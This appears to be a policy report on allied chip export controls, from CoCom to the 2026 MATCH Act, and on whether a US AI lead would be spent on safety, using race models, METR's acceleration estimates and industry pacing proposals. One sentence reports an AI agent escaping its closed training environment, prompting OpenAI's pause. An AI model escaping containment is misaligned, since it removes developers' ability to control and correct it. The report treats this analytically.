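Other sales never came before the committee. A government could decide it didn't need to ask, or settle the matter privately with other leaders, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China. Members could also declare a "national interest exception" and sell despite a refusal. They did so only about a dozen times in 30 years, which suggests they preferred not to defy the committee openly.

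Slow American reviews caused as much resentment as refusals. CoCom's procedures called for a decision within 18 days, and the United States missed the deadline more often than any other member. Some European companies suspected that American officials were holding up their sales to help American competitors.

### Sales that went ahead anyway

In November 1962, the United States tried to enforce a broader embargo to stop the Soviet Union from completing an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It asked its allies not to sell large steel pipe, and it went through NATO because Britain would not have agreed in CoCom. West Germany, which depended most on American protection, made its companies cancel contracts they had already signed. Britain, Italy and Japan sold pipe anyway.

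The embargo delayed the pipeline by about a year and led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe industry. It also left many Europeans believing that Washington had acted to protect American oil companies from cheap Soviet oil. OTA thought this suspicion might be unfounded, but it still affected negotiations in the late 1970s.

Computer exports caused similar trouble. In 1971 the United States agreed to let Britain sell two large computers made by the British company ICL to a Soviet physics institute, after Britain promised to monitor their use. In July 1978 President Carter refused the American company Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS, as a protest over human rights. He reversed the decision in April 1979, but the contract went to a French company. Officials in Bonn complained that allies could not plan around a policy that changed with the political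 mood in Washington.

Those officials also objected to American re-export licences. American law let the Commerce Department control American goods even after a foreign company had bought them, so a French firm had to apply to Washington to resell an American component. This gave the United States influence that did not depend on CoCom's consent. France complained that American companies could escape some of their own government's rules by exporting through European subsidiaries, while French companies waited for American permission.

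### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The most serious known breach of CoCom's rules involved two companies whose governments supported the controls. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold a Leningrad shipyard several advanced milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Norway's state-owned Kongsberg supplied the computerised controllers. Toshiba Machine obtained its export papers by describing the machines as simpler models that needed no CoCom approval.

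An employee of a Japanese trading company reported the sale to CoCom in 1985. Japanese officials at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials, and the case became public only in 1987. American officials blamed the machines for making Soviet submarines quieter, although the Soviet navy had begun building quieter ones before the machines arrived.

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned in the summer of 1987. In 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $16,000, and gave two executives suspended prison sentences. Congress imposed much harsher penalties in a 1988 trade law, which banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years and barred both parent companies from US government contracts for the same period.

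Japan also lengthened prison terms for export violations and hired more licensing officials. American aid had ended by then, but the United States still had leverage as a market. Toshiba sold far more there than to the Soviet Union, so the threat of losing American customers mattered more than anything CoCom could do.

### A successor without a veto

CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in July 1996. By 2002 Wassenaar had 33 members, including Russia, and it named no country as a target. Members agree on lists of military and dual-use goods, but each government decides which sales to allow, and no member can veto another's exports.

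In 2002 GAO found that the United States was the only member of the Wassenaar Arrangement that considered China's purchases of chipmaking equipment a cause for concern. Members did not report their exports of 97 per cent of the electronics items on the arrangement's control lists. They also had not adopted a "no undercut" rule, which would stop one member from selling what another had recently refused to sell.

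In one case GAO described, the United States refused in May 1998 to let the New Jersey company Emcore sell a machine for making special semiconductors to a research institute in Hebei, because the institute might use it for missiles and satellites. The German company Aixtron then sold the institute an equivalent machine. The United States protested to the German government, but Emcore had lost a multimillion-dollar sale and the refusal had not kept the equipment from China. The American position was not entirely consistent, since officials had licensed similar equipment for other Chinese buyers.

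Wassenaar adds items to its lists by consensus, so Russia can block changes. Since 2022 the United States and its partners have therefore relied mainly on national rules that they coordinate.

### Dutch and Japanese controls since 2023

The Netherlands and Japan agreed in early 2023 to restrict exports of advanced chipmaking tools, a few months after the first American rules on AI chips. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Dutch government did the same in September for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. DUV machines print circuits with longer-wavelength light than the newest extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines do. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

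The Dutch government has since tightened its rules several times. In 2024 it began requiring export licences for two older DUV models, and in 2025 it added some measuring and inspection equipment. Prime Minister Rob Jetten's cabinet describes its controls as among the strictest in Europe, according to Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026).

Dutch and Japanese rules still allow more sales than American ones do. They mostly control types of machine, while the United States also restricts sales to many named Chinese companies. Chinese factories can buy older DUV machines and use them to print finer circuits by exposing the same layer several times, although this is slow and ruins more chips.

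The largest gap in allied controls may be servicing. A lithography machine needs regular maintenance, spare parts and software from its maker. American rules restrict what Americans may do for China's most advanced factories, but Dutch and Japanese engineers can still service many machines there. A ban on servicing would gradually reduce what Chinese factories can already make, whereas a ban on new machines limits how fast their output can grow.

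### Korean and Taiwanese factories, and the data-centre hosts

South Korean companies own some of the largest memory factories in China. Samsung has one in Xi'an, and SK Hynix has plants in Wuxi and Dalian. From October 2022 the United States let them keep importing American tools under waivers, which became open-ended a year later. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would revoke the waivers at the end of the year. It then gave both companies licences for 2026 only. BIS said it wanted to let the factories run but not expand or upgrade, which is close to a frozen limit on an ally's property. The same change applied to the Nanjing factory of Taiwan's TSMC.

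An annual licence gives Washington more control but gives the companies less reason to trust it, because a memory factory takes years to pay for itself and its owner must now ask every year for permission to keep buying tools.

Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025, after TSMC had unknowingly made processor parts for Huawei. Another gap is that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could design AI chips and order them from TSMC. *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (Taipei Times, 2026) reported that two American senators, a Republican and a Democrat, asked the Trump administration in June 2026 to prevent this. BIS already required licences for sales to such subsidiaries, but the senators wanted tighter rules for chip manufacturers.

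Southeast Asian countries host data centres that use the restricted chips, and their customs officers see the shipments, though they do not make the chips themselves. Malaysia began requiring permits in July 2025 for anyone who exports or reships advanced American AI chips. Singapore charged three men with fraud over server sales that year. These governments want data-centre investment and have no dispute with China that would lead them to police its companies. BIS's November 2026 rule therefore relies on pressure, including the threat of trade measures. Washington can cut off the chip supply without their help, but it needs them to find out who is using the chips that have already arrived.

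### American jurisdiction over foreign-made goods

The United States claims authority over many foreign products through two rules. One covers goods if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of their value, usually 25 per cent. The other, the Foreign Direct Product Rule, can cover a product with no American parts if its maker used American technology or software, or equipment derived from them. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American tools, so this rule can apply to almost any advanced chip.

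The first large American attempt to impose export controls on companies abroad failed. In June 1982 President Reagan extended the controls to equipment that European subsidiaries and licensees of American companies were making for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. The British and French governments ordered their companies to deliver the equipment, and West Germany and Italy also backed the contracts. Reagan withdrew the measure five months later.

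The method worked much better against Huawei. In 2020 BIS required a licence for chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology, and TSMC stopped supplying the company that September. Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence and did not resist. Huawei later got processor dies from TSMC through shell companies, so even a willing supplier could not fully enforce the rule.

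In October 2023 BIS claimed control over certain machines made by the Dutch company ASML if they contained any American part, unless the exporting country had its own controls on them. The Netherlands started licensing those machines in September 2024, which returned the decisions to the Dutch government. In December 2024 BIS extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule to more chipmaking tools but exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan. For a while, a government could avoid American jurisdiction by adopting similarly strict rules of its own.

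ASML would find it hard to escape American jurisdiction altogether, because it makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego. Its customers also depend on American suppliers for other steps in chipmaking. But each time the United States extends that jurisdiction, it gives foreign toolmakers a reason to replace American parts where they can, and its power over them weakens if they succeed.

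### The MATCH Act

A bill in Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would replace this informal arrangement with a deadline. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, announced it in April 2026. It aims to stop adversaries from buying "chokepoint" tools that they cannot build themselves, according to *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), the announcement from Ricketts' office. That criterion resembles the rolling technical threshold, since a tool would stop being a chokepoint once China could make it. The announcement also promises to "level the global playing field" for American companies, which suggests a commercial motive like the one allies suspected in CoCom.

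The bill would ban sales of immersion DUV machines, the more advanced DUV type, to any buyer in China and restrict five Chinese companies by law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. The five are Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Sponsors want to stop these companies from buying tools for an old factory and then moving them to an advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*. The committee has removed an earlier ban on cryogenic etch tools, which carve deep, narrow holes in chips at very low temperatures.

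The U.S. House draft of the *MATCH Act* (2026) would give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls on sales and servicing. It would require new American regulations by that deadline and again every year. If an ally did not comply, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to equipment from that country's companies. Officials could no longer exempt a country in return for partial cooperation.

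ASML has the most to lose. The bill could cost it up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Stanciuc reported that Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argues that limits on sales would only push Chinese companies to build their own tools faster. Dassen has a financial interest in opposing the limits, since ASML earns between a fifth and a third of its revenue in China, but the growth of the Soviet pipe industry after 1962 is a precedent for his argument.

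The Dutch government has resisted the bill more openly than earlier American demands. On 26 November, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill went "way too far" and that, if it passed, he would ask the American administration not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). The day before, foreign minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own export-control decisions, according to the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online (2026, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also objected.

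Congress has been negotiating whether to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which it hopes to pass before the end of the year. On 2 December Dagblad010 reported that the act had almost no chance of failing as long as it remained tied to the defence bill. The next day Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

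By 8 December the outcome was less certain. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, had called the bill too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that week to argue against it. If the bill is neither included in the defence package nor passed separately before this Congress ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

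The MATCH Act's 150 days of public notice could also defeat part of its purpose. Chinese factories could use the time to stock up on DUV machines and spare parts, as Huawei did with memory before the December 2024 controls, unless the Dutch and Japanese governments stopped issuing licences in the meantime.

### Whether a modest limit wins more help

In 1957 and 1962, most allies abandoned or ignored embargoes they thought excessive, which supports the case for modest limits. The Dutch position today looks similar. The Netherlands already refuses to sell China the newest machines but sells it many older ones, which is roughly a lag, and it objects to a bill that would move it towards denial.

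Allies' view of the threat from China seems to have affected their compliance more than the strictness of American policy did. In the 1990s, American officials were trying to keep China only about two generations behind in chipmaking, a modest aim by today's standards, but no other Wassenaar member helped. European and Japanese authorities licensed advanced tools because they did not see China as a threat. The closest cooperation since CoCom began in 2023, soon after Sullivan announced that the United States would seek the largest possible lead. By then the Dutch and Japanese governments had become more worried about China, and Washington was pressing them hard.

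The evidence that allies value predictability is better. They complained about Carter's reversal, late decisions in CoCom and re-export licences that depended on unrelated disputes. South Korean companies now face a similar problem with their yearly licences. But a strict rule can be as predictable as a fixed lag.

Licensed chip sales also make a fixed lag harder to justify to allies. The United States allows Nvidia to sell the H200 to China and takes a share of the revenue, while members of Congress ask ASML to give up billions of dollars of sales there. Dutch officials could reasonably ask why their company should bear the cost. The United States had the same problem in CoCom, where it was the strictest member but also applied for the most exceptions. Combining a fixed lag for chips with denial for tools, which would fit the Bucy task force's reasoning, would put most of the cost on allied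 companies while most of the revenue went to the United States.

The chokepoint argument is strongest for EUV machines, because ASML is their only maker and the Dutch government already agrees to restrict them. Washington would need to persuade two governments to restrict immersion DUV machines, and three or four to restrict a wide range of other tools. American jurisdiction can replace some of that consent for a time, especially where a country relies on the United States for its defence. But Dutch officials would still have to check what ASML's engineers repair in China, and they are unlikely to look hard for violations of a law they have asked Washington not to enforce.

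## Whether the leader would spend its lead on safety

Even a large and durable lead over China makes AI safer only if the companies that hold it use some of it to test more or move more slowly. Chip rules do not require this, so the choice depends on what the companies want and on which competitors are close behind them.

### The argument for spending a lead

A developer that is well ahead can delay a model to test and fix it and still release the best one on the market, but a developer that is barely ahead would lose customers to a less careful rival if it delayed.

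Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, connected this argument to chip controls in 2025. In January he defended the controls mainly as a way to stop China from matching the United States with millions of chips. In April, in an essay on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), he added the safety argument that if democracies had a clear lead as AI became very powerful, they could "spend" part of it on getting interpretability to work first. He thought well-enforced export controls could provide a lead of one or two years, which might decide whether interpretability tools were ready in time.

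Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further. He had become convinced that companies must not only invest in risk prevention but also improve their models more slowly and make "wise use of the time we gain". His first reason was that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer of 2026. He still worried that declining to build the technology would leave it to authoritarian powers.

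In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the lead should cover, how large it should be and how long it must last, and he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. The size of the lead matters because three months and two years allow very different kinds of safety work.

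In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, estimated how much time developers might have for safety work in different scenarios. In his most favourable case, an international agreement slows development for about ten years. In the next, the US government treats lead time as a top national security priority, and developers can spend one to three years reducing the risk that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. In a third, the government does little, but the leading company is two to nine months ahead of less careful rivals and is willing to spend much of that lead on safety. He also planned for a case in which the leading company spends very little of its lead on safety, and a small group of concerned employees has to do what it can.

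Chip controls bear most directly on the second case. They do little in the third if the less careful rivals are American.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the choice between speed and safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

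Three more variables describe the race:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- *μ* is the range of capability. Each team's capability falls at random between 0 and *μ*, so a high *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

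Suppose that everyone knows everyone else's capability, and that the second-ranked team is Δ behind the leader. To win, it must choose a safety level lower than the leader's by slightly more than Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s*. The second team therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition:

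leader's safety level = lead over the second-ranked team / enmity

If the result is more than 1, the leader takes every precaution.

The model measures a lead, Δ, as a fraction of the delay that full safety precautions would cause. If they would delay a developer by 12 months, a six-month lead is a Δ of 0.5. Under that assumption, the table compares a fixed lag that yields a six-month lead with maximal denial that yields an eight-month lead. It includes two versions of denial, one that leaves enmity unchanged and one that also raises it, for example because Chinese leaders see the controls as an attempt to hold their country down.

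| Policy | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lag | 6 months | 0.6 | 0.83 | 17% |
| Denial, which raises only the lead | 8 months | 0.6 | 1 | 0% |
| Denial, which raises the lead and enmity | 8 months | 1.0 | 0.67 | 33% |

Denial is much safer than the fixed lag in the first version and much more dangerous in the second. It is safer if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. Here the lead grows by a third, so denial is safer as long as enmity stays below 0.8. Nobody has measured enmity between the United States and China on this scale. The model also covers a single moment, so it leaves out the possibility that a fixed lag erodes more slowly.

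Armstrong and his colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer together. When everyone's capability is known, the average gap between first and second is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so it falls from a third of the range with two teams to a sixth with five. Knowing capabilities can also make the race more dangerous than knowing nothing, because a leader that sees a rival just behind it cuts corners. But at low enmity and low *μ*, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

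### What later models change

The 2013 model has one finishing line and one choice of safety level. In 2020 Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts modelled a race over many rounds, in which a developer that skips precautions moves faster but risks a setback or a penalty. They found that the time it takes to win is crucial. If a developer can win soon, those who ignore precautions come out ahead, at the expense of everyone else. In a long race, under some conditions society would gain from more risk-taking, so strict rules for everyone can do harm. If this model is right, a developer with a given lead will be less cautious when the prize looks near.

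Economists first modeled a single planner who weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction. Newer work adds rivals for whom finishing first is worth more than finishing second, and compares their choices with the planner's. The planner could delay for as long as the reduction in risk was worth the lost growth, but a racer must also weigh the chance that waiting will make it lose.

The 2013 model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, which deserves more doubt than it usually gets. Amodei has described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety because customers want it. Where that happens, precautions slow a company less, so the same lead leaves time for more of them. This is probably true of reliability and resistance to misuse, which customers notice, but it is less likely for a danger that would appear only in a far more capable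 model than the one on sale.

### When the nearest rival is American

The model assumes that all teams have the same enmity, but its logic also applies when their enmity differs. The leader's safety level then depends on the follower's enmity, not its own, because the follower decides whether to undercut. With several followers, the leader has to satisfy the condition for each of them, so the lowest value of Δ/*e* sets its safety level.

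Suppose again that full precautions take 12 months. A Chinese company is eight months behind with an enmity of 0.9, which would allow the leader a safety level of 0.74. An American company is three months behind with an enmity of 0.5, which allows only 0.5. The leader chooses 0.5. If denial then pushed the Chinese company back to 12 months, the leader would still choose 0.5.

If American enmity were 0.3 instead, the American company would allow the leader a safety level of 0.83, and the Chinese company would set the limit even though it is much further behind. Denial would then raise the leader's safety level from 0.74 to 0.83, where the American company would become the constraint. Extending the lead over China beyond that point would not make the leader safer until American companies also slowed down.

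There are good reasons to think that American companies often set the limit. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) describes two or perhaps three companies consolidating into an oligopoly with the best models and the money to build the next ones. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) blames "a handful of unencumbered tech companies" racing for market share and investors' money. He notes that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead, preparing to go public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown would have suited Anthropic because it was ahead. Amodei himself wrote that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

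Model rankings change. In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro briefly ranked ahead of all but one American model on one index, and a company that had planned its testing around an American rival would have misjudged its lead.

If competition from other American companies is what keeps the leader from slowing down, a domestic law would do more for safety than a tighter chip rule. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, "or required", to hold it back when something looks wrong. If a law applied to every American developer, the leader could hold a model back without losing ground to a domestic rival, and the time it could spend on safety would depend on its lead over China. Chip controls alone would not change the domestic race, but they would complement the law by protecting that lead,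 without which American companies would have to wait while a foreign one caught up.

### Spending the lead on going faster

The leader is most tempted to use its lead to go faster when AI systems do much of the research, because each improvement then speeds up the next.

The best evidence on how far this has gone is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have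 been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

Their main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

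Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is suspicious of the finding. He calls METR an organisation with close ties to the industry, says Anthropic commissioned the report, and points out that the company was about to go public at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR says it took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models. The timing is a fair reason for caution, but the growth in test scores doesn't depend on what Anthropic told investors. Lambert, who raised his objection before METR's report, thinks AI does speed up AI research but will not lead to a sudden takeoff.

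If METR is right, a lead measured in months no longer means what it used to. The table shows the effect on an eight-month lead at the paces METR considered plausible. The second column shows how many months the progress now made in eight months would have taken at the old pace. The third shows how long a capability gap that used to equal an eight-month lead lasts if the follower speeds up as much as the leader.

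| Pace relative to 2024–25 | Progress within an eight-month lead | Time to close a gap once worth eight months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 8 months |
| 1.3 | 10.4 months | 6.2 months |
| 2 | 16 months | 4 months |
| 3 | 24 months | 2.7 months |

In both columns, a developer that tests at human speed is worse off. If it holds its lead at eight months, it has twice as many new abilities to examine in that time, and if it holds the capability gap instead, it has half the time to examine the same number. AI may also speed up safety work and make up for some of this loss, but only on tasks that do not have to wait for people to read results and decide what to do.

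The speed-up may also differ between developers. METR found that the growth rate was 1.4 times the earlier one across all developers' models, compared with 1.9 times for Anthropic's. METR offered two explanations that don't involve a real difference in progress: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than others are. But if the difference is real, the leader is pulling away by using its own models, and compute becomes more valuable because it determines how many AI researchers a company can run. That would strengthen the case for denying chips to China, but it would also give the leader a stronger reason not to stop.

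### What companies have done so far

Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out that November. When Anthropic began offering Claude to customers in March 2023, it explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month, after spending about six months making it safer.

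These are real cases of companies spending a lead. The Claude case also fits the race model closely, because Anthropic stopped waiting once its lead was mostly gone. Both happened when the chatbot market was new and the companies had far fewer customers and investors to disappoint.

In the clearest recent case, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". So a company will stop without a large lead if something has visibly gone wrong. It is less clear whether it would stop for a danger it only suspected, which is the kind of pause a lead is supposed to allow.

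A company also has to recognise when it has reached the point at which it promised to take more care. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for models that speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Reasonable people could disagree about whether they had, but the example shows how much discretion a developer has over when to start using its lead for safety.

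Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers move faster. Under the race model this may be the right choice, since a follower that learns the leader's methods closes the gap, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the most important part of the finding.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how much of their research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute. The compute figures would show whether a company with a growing lead was devoting more of its compute to safety. Anthropic published its own figures for these measures and said it would expect them to change if companies coordinated on pacing, which implies that they partly reflect competition. It plans to let outside evaluators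 work inside the company and monitor the figures.

### The exchange over common limits

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay proposing a limit that all leading AI companies would observe. The limit would be based on *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Companies would promise not to go below an agreed score until they understood their models' behaviour well enough and had better tools to monitor it.

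Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing that careful companies would fall behind without shared rules. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the promise. Their position is in some tension with Altman's earlier remark, at a Salesforce conference, that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI's September pause is consistent with that remark, but its request for common limits suggests that the company doesn't expect to accept the disadvantages of such steps alone for long.

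Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's scores, said he was eager to work on shared measures, and wrote that developers must avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight. But he pointed out that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. He argued that limiting perplexity would push companies to rely more on that stage, which has safety problems of its own.

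OpenAI's history supports Kaplan on this point. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) pointed out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same perplexity, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o only 127. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity, although they came out almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set at GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. Mowshowitz thinks the measure is worth publishing, but he warned that differences in training data, and in how models split text into pieces, make scores hard to compare between companies.

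Kaplan also worries that companies would use the waiting time to find better ways of training. The worry applies to any pause that limits only the size of the final model. Experiments take most of a project's compute, so a company that postponed the final training run could continue them. When the limit rose, the company would have new methods ready, and its next model could be a larger advance than the one it had delayed.

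Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but judged that the need for shared standards outweighed this. In their race model, Armstrong and his colleagues found that such knowledge usually makes a race more dangerous, though they also noted that teams need trust to reach agreements and that secrecy makes trust harder to build. Publishing the scores makes sense if it leads to an agreement, but otherwise its main effect is to show rivals how close they are.

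Agreement among leading developers will be difficult. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* described Altman presenting to employees three proposals that the industry had discussed, and predicted that OpenAI would soon learn how hard it is to get all of them to accept one. Altman had also limited his own support. In September he called for independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

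### How large a lead each proposal needs

The proposals differ mainly in how long the leader would have to wait. The table converts each waiting time into the compute ratio that would produce a lead of that length, using the formula from the first section in reverse. The last two columns use the growth rates from that section, fourfold a year for compute alone and twelvefold including shared algorithms.

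| Proposal or precedent | Lead needed | Compute ratio, fourfold growth | Compute ratio, twelvefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing as long as OpenAI's for GPT-4 | 6 months | 2 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |
| Greenblatt, a careful company acting alone | 2–9 months | 1.3–2.8 to 1 | 1.5–6.4 to 1 |
| Amodei in 2025, for interpretability | 1–2 years | 4–16 to 1 | 12–144 to 1 |
| Greenblatt, with the US government's backing | 1–3 years | 4–64 to 1 | 12–1,728 to 1 |
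| Amodei in 2026 | No length given | | |
| Pachocki, Altman and Brockman | Until monitoring is good enough | | |

The present ratio of about 5.5 to 1 gives a lead of 15 months at the slower growth rate and eight months at the faster one. Eight months would be slightly more than enough to repeat the GPT-4 testing, but less than the shortest period Amodei had in mind for interpretability.

Under the more cautious assumption, a one-year lead requires a ratio of 12 to 1. A fixed lag could not provide that if it let China buy large quantities of each new generation. AI Frontiers' proposed ceiling of 8 to 1 would give about ten months, and the SCALE Act's 20 to 1 would give about 14. Even the 31 to 1 that IFP calculated for new chips in a year with no exports and no smuggling would give less than 17 months, so no chip policy now under discussion would produce a two-year lead unless American companies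 also kept their algorithms secret.

Faster research would reduce these figures further. If progress in both compute and algorithms doubled in pace across the industry, effective compute would grow 144-fold a year and a ratio of 31 to 1 would equal a lead of about eight months. That is an extreme case, because AI tools speed up research more easily than they speed up data centre construction. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, the lead would be about 12 months.

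The last two proposals in the table fit a chip policy least well, because they would end when companies met a safety standard, not after a set period. A limit that only American companies accepted would in practice last as long as their lead over the best company outside the agreement. If safety research took longer than that, the companies would have to break the limit or let a Chinese developer pass them.

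## How each strategy changes what China does

American rules limit which chips China may buy, but the Chinese government decides whether its companies buy them, how much to spend on replacements, whether to retaliate, and whether to discuss limits on AI. Supporters of a fixed lag and of maximal denial both predict how China will make these decisions, and events in 2026 tested some of those predictions.

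### Chinese chip policy before and after October 2022

China was funding its chip industry long before the October 2022 controls, mainly through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, which invests public money in chipmakers and their suppliers. The government put about 139 billion yuan into the fund in 2014, 204 billion into a successor in 2019 and 344 billion into another in 2024. The amount grew by about 8 per cent a year from 2014 to 2019 and 11 per cent a year from 2019 to 2024. At the earlier rate, the 2024 fund would have held about 299 billion yuan, so the controls may have added roughly 45 billion, or $6 billion.

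That estimate is based on only three funds and leaves out local subsidies and tax breaks. It also counts 2019 as a year without American pressure, although the Trump administration had blacklisted Huawei five months before that year's fund was set up.

The targets were ambitious early on too. In 2015 the government's *Made in China 2025* plan called for domestic suppliers to provide 70 per cent of core components and materials by 2025. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–30 plan set much the same goal in more urgent language, asking for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. Huawei launched its first Ascend training chip in 2019. SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips in 2022, well beyond what experts had thought possible, according to CSIS.

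The controls made more difference to how the state organised the work. In 2023 the Party created a Central Science and Technology Commission, which CSIS places at the level of the Politburo Standing Committee, China's top leadership. Its head, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, is an engineer who also runs the group that approves chip mergers and directs research money to "bottleneck technologies". Galeev and Sastry note support in Chinese policy discussions for a "unified national market", which would stop provinces from competing for the same scarce chips, a problem Soviet ministries never solved.

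Denial probably helped Chinese chipmakers most by giving them customers. State funds could pay for factories but could not make internet companies prefer slower chips with worse software. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), Chinese products made up more than 41 per cent of AI chips shipped in China in 2025, and DeepSeek-V4 runs on several Chinese chip platforms. The Chinese share of computing power was lower. If the average Chinese chip did half the work of the average imported one, 41 per cent of shipments would provide about 26 per cent of new computing power.

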